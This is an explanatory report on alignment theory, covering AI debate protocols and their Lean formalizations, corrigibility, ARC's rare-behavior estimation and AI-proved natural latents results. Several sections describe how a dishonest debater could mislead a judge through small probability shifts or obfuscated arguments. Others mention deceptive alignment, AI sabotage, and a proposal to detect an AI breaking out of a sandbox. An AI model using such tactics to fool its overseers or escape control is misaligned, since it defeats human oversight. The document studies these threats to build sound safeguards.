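In the simplest version, people always give the same answer to the same question. One AI, the proponent, carries out the whole plan and writes down every step, predicting each human answer. The other, the critic, points to one step it considers wrong. The judge checks only that step, which takes at most one question to a person. If the proponent's result is wrong, at least one step must be wrong, and the critic can find it by carrying out the plan itself. If every step is right, the critic has no error to point to.

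The game is zero-sum, because whatever one debater gains the other loses. The honest debater might have needed unlimited computing power to win the 2018 version. In the 2023 version, it does little more work than carrying out the plan once, and it wins even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. Only the judge's queries take up people's time, because the debaters predict what people would say instead of asking them.

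### When people disagree

The paper's main theorem covers people who disagree. If three quarters of raters would call a study flawed, each query returns "yes" with probability 3/4, independently of all other queries. The proponent can't be wrong for writing down "no" once, so it has to state the probability instead. At each question:

1. The proponent states the probability of a yes.
2. Each debater picks a number between 0 and 1 without seeing the other's. They add the numbers and drop the whole part, so the result is random if either of them picked at random. If it is no larger than the stated probability, they record a yes.
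3. The critic may stop the debate and challenge the probability. The judge then asks many people, and the proponent loses if its figure is too far from the share who said yes.

If the critic never objects, the plan's result stands.

A dishonest proponent could shift thousands of probabilities by amounts too small for the judge to notice. To limit the effect, the theorem assumes that the plan is K-Lipschitz, meaning that if every answer's probability changes by at most δ, the chance that the plan outputs yes changes by less than K times δ. K is about 1 for a plan that picks one of 1,000 studies at random and reports a person's verdict on it, but about 1,000 for a plan that reports whether the number of flawed studies is odd, because one changed answer reverses the result.

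For a plan with T steps, the honest debater's work grows roughly as K²T log T, while the number of questions the judge asks grows as K² and does not depend on T. The judge accepts a yes answer with probability at least 3/5 if it is right and at most 2/5 if it is wrong. Taking the majority verdict of about 130 debates would raise the chance of a correct outcome to 99 percent.

The constants are large. The paper sets d to 150K, rounded up, and has the judge ask 192d² ln 100 questions about a challenged step. With K = 1, that is about 20 million questions, and the judge tolerates an error of 1/600. Debate therefore saves human effort only if the plan needs more than 20 million judgments. The paper uses a loose form of the Chernoff bound, which limits the probability that a sample average is far from the true one. Hoeffding's inequality, a sharper standard bound, would cut the number of questions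 to a sixth. An AI could easily make this improvement.

The proof relies on the fact that if the proponent's probabilities are all slightly off, one can imagine a different group of people for whom they are exactly right. The debate then runs like an honest one with those people as the oracle, and by the Lipschitz condition the result changes by less than 1/150. The limit of 2/5 is the sum of 1/3, the highest chance that the plan itself outputs a wrong yes, and error allowances of 1/150, 1/25 and 1/50.

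### Irving's version in Lean

In *Formalizing a theoretical AI safety result*, Irving (2023) calls the result "a fairly simple theorem" and the paper a baby step. He says he formalized it mainly to learn Lean 4. The proof takes only a few pages on paper, but he had to define much of what the statement needed.

Mathlib already had probability distributions, but Irving wrote his own type, limited to finitely many outcomes, to avoid repeatedly proving that infinite sums converge. He wasn't fully confident in this choice. Ordinary Lean functions have no running time, so to measure effort he defined a kind of computation that can only return a result, draw a random value or query an oracle. It can use the oracle only through queries, so Lean can count how many each player makes.

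With these definitions, the debate protocol takes 17 lines of code. The repository's description, *Stochastic doubly-efficient debate formalization*, lists seven files: four for the definitions and the protocol, one for the final theorems, one for the details of the proof and one for the query counts.

The Lean theorem covers less than the paper's. It counts only oracle queries as time, leaves out memory, and replaces the debaters' joint random number with a trusted coin (Irving's finite distributions can't express a uniformly random number between 0 and 1). The constants also differ, and the paper advises readers who are unsure to trust the Lean ones.

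When Irving announced the result, Kevin Buzzard asked whether "completeness 3/5 and soundness 3/5" were marks out of five. Irving explained that they were probabilities of success and called his wording "pretty lazy". The paper defines soundness as the probability that the judge accepts a wrong answer, which is at most 2/5. If a formalizer combined the paper's definition with Irving's number, the theorem would be worthless, because a judge who ignored the debate and accepted answers 3/5 of the time would satisfy it.

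The Lipschitz condition is also easy to formalize incorrectly. The paper states it for "any other oracle" and uses "less than" rather than "at most". If a formalizer wrote "for every oracle", the condition would also compare the oracle with itself and require 0 < 0. No plan could meet it, so the theorem would be vacuously true.

A more serious difference arises when a plan repeats a question. Suppose people are evenly divided on a question, and a plan asks it 8 million times and reports a shift in opinion if the first half of the answers contains at least 1,000 more yeses than the second. Opinion is steady, so the right answer is no, and the plan reports a shift only about 24 percent of the time. By the paper's definition K is less than 1, because an oracle gives the question the same probability in both halves, and changing that probability can only make a false report rarer.

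A dishonest proponent can claim that the probability is a twelfth of a percentage point above 50 percent in the first half and a twelfth of a point below it in the second. Each error is half of what the judge tolerates, so a challenge would practically never succeed. But the first half would then have about 6,700 more yes answers than the second, and the plan would almost certainly report a shift. The proof fails here because no single oracle gives the same question two different probabilities. The paper's protocol, taken literally, therefore fails for plans like this one.

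Irving's code appears to avoid the problem. It passes all earlier answers with each question, so a repeated question counts as a new one with its own probability. On that reading, K for this plan is in the thousands, and the theorem guarantees little. Anyone who builds on the theorem should therefore start from the Lean definitions.

### Which parts could an AI have done?

If a theorist proved this theorem today, the work could divide like this:

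| Topic | What a human has to decide | What an AI prover could supply |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgment | To model it as an oracle with independent random answers | A limit on how far a sample of answers strays from the true share |
| Effort | To count only oracle queries | The number of queries each player makes |
| Small errors | To require that the plan is K-Lipschitz | Proof that small misstatements change the result by less than 1/150 |
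| Success | That the judge should be right at least 3/5 of the time | Proof that the constants achieve this |

A current AI prover could very probably do everything in the last column, since the proof is short and uses standard tools. Irving, who does formal verification as a hobby, said in The Cognitive Revolution's *Situational Awareness in Government, with UK AISI Chief Scientist Geoffrey Irving* that AI agents had become good enough for that work only a few weeks earlier.

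The division is less clean than the table suggests. The theorem includes the Lipschitz condition because a proof without it fails. Errors of about 1/T at each of T steps can add up to a large error. A theorist who delegated the theorem without the condition would need the AI to explain why the proof failed.

### What the theorem assumes about the world

People may not answer like the oracle in the theorem. The theorem lets them disagree, but it defines correctness by the probabilities of their answers, so a bias that most people share becomes part of what counts as correct. In the comments on *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), a reader asked what would happen if people always rated gloomy claims as improbable. Irving replied that systematic bias can make the result unsafe even without debate, when people check every step. He was particularly worried about using AI for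 safety research, because "people love to be optimistic" about new safety schemes.

The honest debater also has to predict people very accurately. When K = 1, the debater in the paper's proof estimates the share of people who would say yes to within a twelfth of a percentage point. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that this may attribute too much power to AI systems, and ask whether an approximately correct oracle would be enough.

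The theorem also does not show that training will find the winning honest strategy it proves to exist. Two AIs that practice against each other may settle on something else, so experiments have to test this. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, found that debate beat simpler methods only when the weak judge was above a certain level of capability.

Finally, someone has to ask the right question, because the theorem defines the correct answer as whatever the plan would output. If the caffeine plan doesn't exclude studies funded by coffee companies, the debaters will faithfully enforce the flawed plan. In another version of the theorem, the AI also proposes and justifies the plan, but people still have to be able to judge each step of the justification.

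A prover can't establish any of these things about the world, but it can show how much the guarantee depends on them. For example, it could work out how the guarantee weakens as the debaters' predictions get worse.

### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

The 2023 protocol requires the honest proponent to write out the whole argument in steps that people can judge. An AI might reach an answer through shortcuts that people can't judge, and an argument without those shortcuts could be too long to write.

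An obvious remedy is to argue recursively. The proponent splits its claim into smaller claims, the critic picks one, and they repeat this until a person can judge what remains. But a dishonest proponent can split an easy question into hard ones. Suppose it claims that a 600-digit number is prime when it is the product of two large secret primes. A fast test shows both debaters that the claim is false. The proponent divides the possible factors into ten ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor. Both debaters know that at least one of these claims is false, but neither knows which. If the proponent keeps dividing the chosen range by ten, the critic has to guess correctly about 600 times in a row.

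This is known as the obfuscated arguments problem. Beth Barnes ran into it in experiments with human debaters and described it in 2020. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a post about the 2023 paper, explores a possible defense. The critic multiplies two primes of its own and asks a fresh copy of the proponent about the product, which would show that the proponent can't answer such questions. This works for factoring, but the post also gives a counterexample in which nobody can make a puzzle together with its solution, using some puzzles based on cryptographic hash functions, which scramble data in a way that is hard to reverse. An AI prover could help a theorist find such counterexamples sooner.

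### Betting on the subclaims

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) changed the rules so that the critic no longer has to find the flaw. A prover splits the claim into subclaims, and an estimator gives each one a probability. The prover then picks a subclaim whose probability it thinks is too high or too low, and says which. They repeat this with the chosen subclaim until a person judges the last one.

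Suppose a dishonest prover offers ten subclaims, one of them false, and neither AI knows which. The estimator can give each a probability of 90 percent. The prover will probably pick a true one, so the estimator is off by only 10 percentage points. If the prover does the same again, the estimator can raise its probability to 99 percent. The prover earns very little because its reward depends on the size of the error.

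The new rules make it harder for an honest prover to win, because the estimator can cast a little doubt on every subclaim. The theorem therefore requires a stable argument, in which changing every subclaim's probability by less than ε changes the main claim's probability by less than ρε, where ρ is below 1. An argument that needs all ten of its independent subclaims is unstable, because lowering each subclaim's probability from 100 to 95 percent lowers the conclusion's to 60 percent. If the conclusion needs only a majority of nine independent subclaims, the same change lowers its probability by about 0.003 percentage points. Mathematical proofs are usually unstable because every step has to hold, but Lean can check those.

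Only an honest prover needs its argument to be stable. The estimator can keep a dishonest prover's average reward low even when the argument is unstable, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe stability as a condition for usefulness rather than safety. At equilibrium, when neither AI can gain much by changing its strategy, the prover answers correctly with probability above 1 − 4ε, or above 96 percent when ε = 0.01.

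The proof shows that a small enough estimator exists, but it constructs the estimator with an algorithm that needs to know the true answers, so nobody could build it. The limit on the estimator's size is also very large, because it includes a factor of 2 to the power 2q, where q is the number of subclaims per round. With ε = 0.1, q is around 80 or more, which makes this factor about 10⁴⁸ or more. This still counts as efficient because the theorem treats q as a constant.

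Barnes was impressed by the technical work but did not think it should change anyone's mind much about whether obfuscated arguments are a problem, and Irving agreed. Barnes later added that she doesn't think the protocol solves her original examples. The paper's acknowledgments credit Lean with exposing gaps in Irving's understanding of earlier versions of the proof.

One way to make an argument stable is to support each claim with many independent pieces of evidence and take a majority vote. But the judge can't confirm that the evidence is independent by asking more questions. *Correlated evidence can quietly break debate's stability construction*, a short note by an independent researcher who asks readers to check it, shows that if all the pieces share a blind spot that makes them all wrong together 5 percent of the time, the majority is also wrong 5 percent of the time, however many pieces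 there are. This version of debate therefore needs independence for safety as well as usefulness.

### Doing without the second AI

Debate also depends on having two well-matched AIs. Irving says the estimator has to know what the prover knows, which is plausible if they are copies of one model but not if the prover is much stronger. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) ask in *How to Avoid Debate* whether a single untrusted AI could convince the judge.

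Computer scientists have long known how a weak verifier can check a strong prover's work on an exactly specified computation. These methods fail when the computation includes queries to an oracle. Researchers have proved that no method works for every such computation, because the result may depend on every one of the oracle's answers, and the verifier would then have to check them all. Chen and colleagues therefore consider only computations that are ε-robust, meaning that the result stays the same if at most a fraction ε of the oracle's answers are wrong.

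In one of their protocols, the AI writes down every question and answer and sends the judge a short cryptographic fingerprint of the list, so that it can't change the list later. The AI then proves that the plan, run with those answers, gives the claimed result. The judge picks some entries at random and checks them with a person, much as the supervisor in the opening section samples an AI's answers. The supervisor theorem assumed that the AI can't predict which answers the supervisor will read. The fingerprint works just as well, because it makes the AI fix its answers before the judge chooses.

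This protocol is secure only against an AI with realistic computing power, since an AI with unlimited computing power could forge the fingerprint. It also assumes that human answers are fixed rather than random. Everything in the plan except the human judgments has to be an exact program.

Each change to the theory came with a new condition on the argument:

| Theorem | Who argues | Condition |
|---|---|---|
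| Doubly-efficient debate (2023) | Proponent and critic | Lipschitz: small changes in human answers barely change the result |
| Prover-estimator debate (2025) | Prover and estimator | Stable: errors shrink on the way from subclaims to the main claim |
| Single-prover proofs (2026) | One AI | Robust: a small share of wrong answers doesn't change the result |

Someone had to think of each condition before anyone could delegate the proof.

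### A lemma ready to hand over

Brown-Cohen and colleagues ended their 2023 paper with open questions, including whether debate can verify some class of computations when the human judge is wrong about a limited set of questions. The robustness condition from 2026 suggests a simple lemma for the version of this question in which people's answers are fixed.

Suppose a plan asks T questions and its result stays the same as long as at most k answers are wrong. Suppose also that the judge, answering every question in the plan, would get at most k wrong. Then debate should still reach the right result. If that result is yes, the proponent should have a transcript that survives whichever step the critic picks. If it is no, the critic should be able to defeat every transcript. In Lean, this becomes:

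```
def run (g : List Bool → Bool) : Nat → List Bool
  | 0 => []
  | n + 1 => run g n ++ [g (run g n)]

def errors (truth g : List Bool → Bool) (T : Nat) : Nat :=
  ((List.range T).filter fun n =>
    g (run g n) != truth (run g n)).length

def Robust (truth out : List Bool → Bool) (T k : Nat) : Prop :=
  ∀ g, errors truth g T ≤ k → out (run g T) = out (run truth T)

def Accepts (judge out : List Bool → Bool)
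    (a : List Bool) (i : Nat) : Prop :=
  out a = true ∧ a[i]? = some (judge (a.take i))

theorem fallible_judge (truth judge out : List Bool → Bool)
    (T k : Nat) (hT : 0 < T)
    (robust : Robust truth out T k)
    (few : errors truth judge T ≤ k) :
    (out (run truth T) = true →
      ∃ a : List Bool, a.length = T ∧
        ∀ i < T, Accepts judge out a i) ∧
    (out (run truth T) = false →
      ∀ a : List Bool, a.length = T →
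        ∃ i < T, ¬ Accepts judge out a i) := by
  sorry
```

Given the answers so far, `truth` returns the right answer to the next question and `judge` returns the judge's answer. `out` turns the full list of answers into the plan's result, and `run` builds that list one answer at a time. The judge accepts a transcript if the transcript's result is yes and the judge agrees with the step the critic picked.

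The author should try some small cases before delegating the lemma. If there are no questions, the critic has no step to point to, so the lemma would be false without the assumption `0 < T`. If k = 0, the judge makes no mistakes and every plan is robust, so the lemma should reduce to the simple debate in which the judge checks one step.

An example with three questions shows that the assumptions can hold together. Suppose the right answer to each is yes, the plan reports the majority, k is 1, and the judge wrongly answers no to the first question. The result is still correctly yes, but the winning transcript is "no, yes, yes". A proponent that wrote the true answers would lose, because the critic would point to the first step and the judge would reject it. The lemma guarantees a correct final result, but the protocol rewards the proponent for copying the judge's mistakes. Making truthful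 transcripts win would require a different protocol.

The author also has to decide how to count mistakes. This version counts every wrong answer, so a blind spot about a question the plan asks 50 times counts as 50 mistakes. Counting it once would make the lemma false for some plans. The statement also ignores the effort needed to find the winning transcript. Accounting for that effort would require something like Irving's type for computations that make queries.

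The proof is short. A transcript that survives every possible challenge must match the judge's own answers at every step, so robustness guarantees the right result. A current AI prover would probably need only minutes to find the proof. The author should also ask the prover to try to disprove the statement.

A version for people who disagree would be more useful and harder to state. The author would have to decide what it means for a random answer to be wrong. It could mean that most people give the wrong answer, or that the share who say yes differs too much from what it would be after careful thought. These definitions lead to different theorems, and an AI could try to prove either.

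## Which parts of alignment theory are stated precisely enough to hand over, and what has been tried?

Before a theorist can delegate a lemma, three things have to exist: definitions that researchers in the area agree on, an open statement written in those terms, and a Lean library that can express it. Debate comes fairly close, because its theorists publish exact open questions and Irving has written some of the definitions in Lean. Five other areas of alignment theory compare roughly like this:

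| Area | Agreed definitions? | Open statements in those terms? | Lean library? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shutdown and corrigibility | Several rival ones | Few | Games, since 2026, outside Mathlib |
| Self-reference and logical induction | Yes | Some, but the most useful ones are vague | Logic is easy to express, running time is hard |
| Infra-Bayesian learning theory | Within a small group | Yes | Only the underlying probability theory |
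| Natural latents | Yes | Yes | Mathlib is nearly enough |
| Estimating a network's behavior | For the simplest estimates | Yes, for random networks | Only the underlying probability theory |

As far as the public record shows, by December 2026 natural latents was the only one of the five in which an AI had proved a new result that outsiders had checked.

### Shutdown as a game

A corrigible AI lets people correct it or switch it off. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) restates a standard definition with five conditions. The AI pursues its normal goal until someone presses its shutdown button, and then it shuts down. It has no incentive to stop people from pressing the button or to press the button itself. Any AI it builds also respects shutdown commands.

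"Incentive" has an exact meaning only inside a model of the AI's knowledge and goals, and theorists have built several such models. The simplest is the off-switch game, which Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues published in 2017. A robot is considering an action but does not know its value u to a person. It can act, switch itself off, or ask the person, who allows the action only if u is positive. Asking is worth the average of max(u, 0), which is at least as much as acting (the average of u) or switching off (0). So a robot whose goal is the person's good does at least as well on average by asking.

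Suppose u is 10 with probability 60 percent and −10 otherwise. Acting is worth 2 on average, switching off is worth 0, and asking a person who always makes the right call is worth 6. If the person makes the wrong call 40 percent of the time, asking is worth only 2, the same as acting, and if they are wrong more often, the robot should act without asking. If the robot already knows u, it gains nothing by asking, even if the person is always right. An AI could prove all of this in Lean within minutes, but the proofs would not show how often people make the wrong call or whether a real AI would be unsure of what people want.

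*Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (2026) is an even clearer case of a theorem whose content lies in its assumptions. The idea is to give an AI the goal of being shut down and to put the button just outside an inner sandbox. Any AI strong enough to break out would then press it and reveal its strength. An "informal theorem" concludes that people will never create a dangerous AI, provided that:

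- an AI with dangerous abilities would have had to be strong enough to break out;
- abilities grow gradually, so people will try a merely strong AI before a dangerous one;
- the strong AI will break out and press the button immediately;
- people will then stop building stronger ones.

The proof takes one sentence, so delegating it would save no time. People who doubt the conclusion will doubt one of the assumptions, most likely the last one.

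Even a correct theorem with reasonable assumptions may not support the claim people cite it for. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) examines whether the leading formal versions of the problem give reason to think advanced AIs would be catastrophically hard to shut down. It concludes that understanding the problem more clearly may cast doubt on traditional arguments for existential risk.

### Proofs about provers

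Agent foundations has some of the most exact mathematics in the field. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) studies two programs that can read each other's source code. Each program does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. One program, FairBot, cooperates only if it finds a proof that its opponent will cooperate with it. It never cooperates with a program that defects against it. When FairBot plays a copy of itself, a result in logic called Löb's theorem shows that both copies find the proof and cooperate, even though the reasoning looks circular.

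Write □x for "the system can prove x". Löb's theorem says that if the system can prove □x → x, it can prove x. Payor's lemma reaches the same conclusion from a different premise, □(□x → x) → x, and has a much shorter proof. It needs no library at all:

```
theorem payor {S : Type} (imp : S → S → S) (box : S → S)
    (Prov : S → Prop)
    (mp : ∀ a b, Prov (imp a b) → Prov a → Prov b)
    (weaken : ∀ a b, Prov (imp a (imp b a)))
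    (chain : ∀ a b c, Prov (imp a b) → Prov (imp b c) → Prov (imp a c))
    (nec : ∀ a, Prov a → Prov (box a))
    (dist : ∀ a b, Prov (imp (box (imp a b)) (imp (box a) (box b))))
    (x : S) (h : Prov (imp (box (imp (box x) x)) x)) : Prov x := by
  have h1 := mp _ _ (dist x (imp (box x) x)) (nec _ (weaken x (box x)))
  have h2 := chain _ _ _ h1 h
  exact mp _ _ h (nec _ h2)
```

`S` is the collection of sentences, `imp a b` is the sentence "a implies b", `box a` is the sentence "a is provable", and `Prov` picks out the sentences the system can prove. The next five lines are ordinary rules of logic.

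Theorists like Payor's lemma mainly because it might extend to probabilities. According to the wiki page *Payor's Lemma*, a probabilistic version could let programs cooperate while uncertain about each other, and Löb's theorem does not extend in this way. A theorist could delegate several versions, but would first have to write each one down, deciding what replaces `Prov` when a system is only 90 percent sure of a sentence and whether the five rules should still hold.

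Logical induction, which Scott Garrabrant and four colleagues introduced in 2016, deals with uncertainty of this kind. Each day, a logical inductor gives every mathematical sentence a price between 0 and 1, as if the sentence were a bet that pays 1 if true. By definition, no trader with an efficiently computable strategy can make unlimited profits from these prices while risking only a limited amount. The definition is exact, and Garrabrant's group proved that logical inductors exist. But Lean has no ready-made definition of an efficient trader, a gap Irving also had to fill for debate. The most useful open question is whether a practical version exists, but "practical" has no agreed meaning.

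Infra-Bayesian learning theory, which Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel developed, deals with agents whose world is too complicated for any of their hypotheses to be exactly right. Such an agent works with sets of probabilities and plans for the worst one. If it knows only that the chance of drawing a red ball is between 30 and 60 percent, it values a bet that pays $1 on red at 30 cents and a bet that pays $1 on any other color at 40 cents. Researchers typically try to prove a limit on how much an agent loses while it learns, and such limits make good lemmas to delegate. However, few people outside a small group could judge the formal statements. The nearest work in Lean concerns ordinary learning algorithms. *Towards Formalizing Reinforcement Learning Theory* (2025) is an early attempt to formalize results about them, and it relies on human experts to compare the formal statements with the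 informal ones.

### Estimating what a network does without testing it

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) wants to estimate how often a model would behave catastrophically, even when this is too rare to show up in any test. The usual way to estimate such a rate is to sample, but cutting the error by a factor of ten takes about a hundred times as many samples, and a deceptive model might behave well on all of them.

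ARC illustrates its alternative with the task of estimating an average score over the whole numbers below 2³⁰, where a number scores +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number. The true average is very close to zero, but if 60 of 100 random numbers score +1, sampling gives an estimate of 0.2. ARC would start from the guess that the two scores are equally common and that different numbers' scores are independent. The 100 tests then give information only about those 100 numbers, so the estimate moves from 0 to 20/2³⁰, or about 0.00000002.

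Mathematicians already knew that the scores are equally common. ARC said the lack of correlation was unproven but would follow from the Riemann hypothesis, which was still open when ARC wrote. ARC chose the example only to explain its method, so its research did not depend on proving the hypothesis.

ARC's central conjecture, the matching sampling principle, is that every kind of network has a "mechanistic" estimator that does at least as well as sampling on random networks of that kind. For one simple kind, ARC already has an algorithm that estimates the average output faster than sampling. Its researchers think other cases can go to academics who specialize in each type of computation. An AI could take them on too, but ARC has no clear definition of "mechanistic". If a researcher asked only for an algorithm that beats sampling, the AI might return one that tests the network on evenly spread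 inputs. That sometimes beats random sampling, but it still relies on the untested inputs resembling the tested ones, which ARC wants to avoid.

ARC's other goals are harder to hand over. It has a list of bounded technical problems about handling real users' questions instead of random inputs, but they currently require too much background to give to outsiders. It doesn't fully understand any nontrivial example of how to describe the structure that training puts into a network. It has spent little time recently on what to align the model to. It also hopes to detect when a model's output looks good for the wrong reasons, but nobody has stated this as a well-defined conjecture. If this worked, it would solve deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well only to avoid correction.

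### The natural latents conjecture

Suppose two people watch the same coin toss, and each writes down the result followed by a random number of their own. If you already know the result, reading one note doesn't help you predict the other, and you can learn the result from either note alone. The result is then a natural latent of the two notes. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, use this idea to ask when two agents that make the same predictions using different concepts can translate between those concepts. A good answer might help people find human concepts inside an AI.

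Real cases fit only approximately, so Wentworth and Lorell measure errors in bits. One error is the information the two notes still share once the latent is known. The others measure how far each note falls short of determining the latent, by either of two standards. The deterministic standard counts all the uncertainty about the latent that remains after reading one note, and the stochastic standard counts only the part that the other note could remove. If the latent is the toss plus an extra coin flip that neither person saw, the stochastic errors are all zero, but each note leaves one bit of uncertainty by the deterministic standard.

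In this example one can drop the extra flip. The conjecture is that whenever a stochastic latent has total error ε, there is a deterministic one with total error at most Cε, where C is the same for every pair of observations.

Wentworth and Lorell offered a $500 bounty for a proof and spent most of four months on the problem. They announced a proof in *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*, but Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood found a mistake in one step. The step neglected a term that should vanish as two probability distributions approach each other. In the proof, the probabilities shrank along with the difference between them, so the term never became negligible. Wentworth and Lorell thought it more than 80 percent likely that this was fatal to a large part of their theory, and began to wonder whether they were measuring error the wrong way. In October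 2025 Lorell published *Resampling Conserves Redundancy & Mediation (Approximately) Under the Jensen-Shannon Divergence*, which repairs the step by using a different measure of error.

About a year after the failed proof, Lorell spent roughly a month trying ways to have language models prove the original conjecture in Lean, and one approach worked. The resulting proof gives C = 1771. Lorell did not publish a prose version because the argument was too ugly.

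Lorell's proof was checked unusually well. Another researcher had formalized the conjecture by hand before seeing Lorell's version. With a little connecting code, he used Lorell's proof to prove his own statement, then ran the result through a comparator. Lorell's statement is therefore unlikely to contain a mistake that makes it easier to prove, unless both people misunderstood the conjecture in the same way.

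A constant of 1771 is nearly useless in practice. If the stochastic errors add up to 0.001 bits, the theorem guarantees only that some deterministic latent has errors below 1.771 bits, which is more than the information in a coin toss. Other people then used their own AI systems to lower the constant to 698, 517, 96 and finally below 7, which reduces the bound in the example to 0.007 bits. Lorell's experiments had suggested a true value near 1.84, but a computer calculation with exact arithmetic showed that the constant must be more than 2.

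AI also refuted a stronger version of the theorem. One participant disliked that the theorem adds the errors together, and wanted the deterministic latent to explain the link between the two observations at least as well as the stochastic one. Claude Opus 5 found a counterexample. Let X be a fair coin toss and Y a copy of it that is wrong 10 percent of the time. The stochastic latent reveals X with probability 1 percent and is otherwise blank. It explains a little of the link, so the deterministic latent must explain some of it too. Any deterministic latent that does so has an error of at least 0.47 bits in how well the observations determine it, 100 times the stochastic latent's 0.0047. If the stochastic latent reveals X with probability 0.1 percent, the ratio is 1,000, so no constant factor can bound it. The participant agreed and started on a weaker version.

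One person had pushed Claude Fable toward a similar proof for about three weeks and gave up, because it kept finding and fixing flaws and he could not tell how much of the argument was real. Another used GPT-5.6 to extend the theorem to any number of observations, checked the formal statements, and was happy with them. He later noticed that they covered latents recoverable from all but one of the observations, when he had meant latents recoverable from any single observation. A later version proved both cases.

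The lemma was useful, but it is unclear how useful. Wentworth and Lorell reconsidered their basic measure of error because they couldn't prove the conjecture, which turned out to be true with the original measure. With the 2026 prover, they might have avoided that detour. But one of the people who worked hardest on the constant said he didn't think the problem was especially important to the wider research program. Understanding of the theorem has also lagged behind its proof. Lorell expects a proof with a nearly optimal constant to reveal more about why the theorem holds, and another researcher has promised to study one for as long as it takes.

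### The rest of the record

Few cases are known outside natural latents. The clearest is the geometry theorem that Resolution's agents formalized for about $135,000, but that result was already known and mathematicians had settled its definitions. *From Axioms to Algorithms* (2025) presents a Lean proof of the von Neumann–Morgenstern utility theorem as a foundation for AI alignment. By this theorem, from the 1940s, anyone whose choices between gambles meet a few conditions acts as if maximizing the average of some numerical score. The proof confirms what economists already knew, but does not settle whether an aligned AI should have such preferences.

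*What comes with cheap math?* describes work still in progress. Its author is rewriting a stock of AI-generated results by hand to make sure he understands them. Because this is slow, he has released the raw material so that others can help. He now thinks the bottleneck is taste or discernment.

The whole record is therefore one conjecture with several follow-ups, one or two formalizations of known theorems, and some results that still need vetting. By comparison, OpenAI's October release alone contained 372 groups of results. Some alignment theorists probably use AI provers without writing about it, so the true number is probably higher. But nobody has run an AI on a long list of open statements in alignment theory, because no such list exists in Lean.

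### Libraries and question banks

When OpenAI's first reasoning models appeared, one theorist who works on debate warned colleagues that this was their last chance to write formal statements. Mathlib had almost no game theory, so he would have had no way to check proofs about any of his research questions, even from a model that reasoned perfectly.

Most of that gap has closed, though outside Mathlib. *EconCSLib* (Bei, Ma and colleagues, 2026) is a Lean library for computational economics with more than 40,000 lines and 1,300 theorems. It defines a game by each player's possible strategies and a payoff for every combination of them. It also covers Nash equilibria, games with several rounds, auctions, voting rules and games in which players lack information about one another. With these definitions, a theorist should be able to state the off-switch game without building much from scratch.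 Garg (2026) independently built another library with the same name by extracting reusable definitions from research papers.

Bei and colleagues also store open problems as theorems that end in `sorry`. One is whether people can always divide a set of indivisible goods so that nobody would envy anyone else's share if any single item were removed from it. The answer is yes for up to three people and unknown for four. Once such a problem is in the library, any AI prover can attempt it, and partial results can build up using the same definitions.

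Alignment theory has nothing comparable. Its open problems are mostly stated in prose, as in the UK AISI's research agenda. Bei and colleagues found AI very effective at filling in short proofs and repairing them after a definition changed, but much less reliable at choosing definitions that captured the intended idea and that later work could reuse. Writing a library for corrigibility or infra-Bayesian agents would consist largely of choosing such definitions, and someone would have to revise it whenever the theory changed.

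### Resolution's plans

Geoffrey Irving, formerly of the UK AISI, is a co-founder and the chief scientist of Resolution, a nonprofit that combines researchers from AISI's alignment team with Timaeus, a group that studies how neural networks learn. It launched as Sequent (*Geoffrey Irving's Shortform*). Coefficient Giving granted it $108 million up front and another $52 million that depends on hiring and on how much computing it needs (*Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*). Resolution hopes to have 40 to 80 staff within two years.

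Irving told 80,000 Hours that theory may be easier to automate than experiments because proofs provide a reward that a machine can verify. He also said that the big AI companies do hardly any theory, so a large theoretical effort would add something new. According to Resolution's founding plan, "a proof is worth a thousand experiments" as a way to tell which automated research is promising.

Resolution aims for asymptotic guarantees, which are theorems that a training method makes unsafe behavior acceptably rare if one trains for long enough on enough data. Such theorems exist for some simple learning algorithms but not for neural networks. For neural networks, Resolution would assume certain things about training, prove the guarantee from those assumptions, and use experiments to bring real training closer to them. It does not promise to prove that a real AI is safe. It calls its future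 proofs "toy" and says that experiments could always add to the confidence a formal proof gives.

Its research areas are supposed to produce problems for one another. For example, learning theorists could study whether training ever reaches the equilibrium that a debate theorem describes. Work like ARC's has also produced conjectures in complexity theory that specialists elsewhere might settle. In both cases, one group could state a lemma and someone else, or an AI, could prove it.

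Even so, Resolution expects its early automation to involve people and coding agents building up large projects together, unlike the AI work on Erdős problems, in which systems ran alone through a long list of well-defined questions. It also thinks that choosing good definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics, and that AI models are clearly worse at this than the best human researchers. Irving told 80,000 Hours that alignment theory's core concepts still have gaps, but that so few people have tried to define them that there may be easy progress left.

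### Whether to automate the checkable work first

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith gives the most developed argument for starting with work that people can check. He wants AI systems to do alignment research at least as well as the best human experts, because human researchers are few and slow and may not have much time. Apart from sabotage by the AIs, he worries most about evaluation. If people can't tell good research from bad, they can't train an AI to do good research or trust its results.

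Carlsmith thinks some alignment research is much easier to evaluate than the rest. Experiments give feedback, and formal methods such as proof checking can confirm a derivation. People can judge "conceptual alignment research" only by thinking about it, because it has neither of these checks, and experts already disagree about which existing work is good. He therefore proposes automating the checkable research first, on a huge scale, and using it to improve how people judge everything else. AIs could, for instance, test oversight schemes, study how training generalizes, and look for signs that a model is scheming.

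Most of his examples are experiments, and there is early evidence that AI can do some of that work. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) covers ten failures that benchmarks or automated audits can measure, and notes that its results may not extend to open-ended research. Lemmas fit into his plan mainly through oversight schemes such as debate. If AI provers help theorists improve these schemes, people could use them to judge conceptual work that proof checkers can't.

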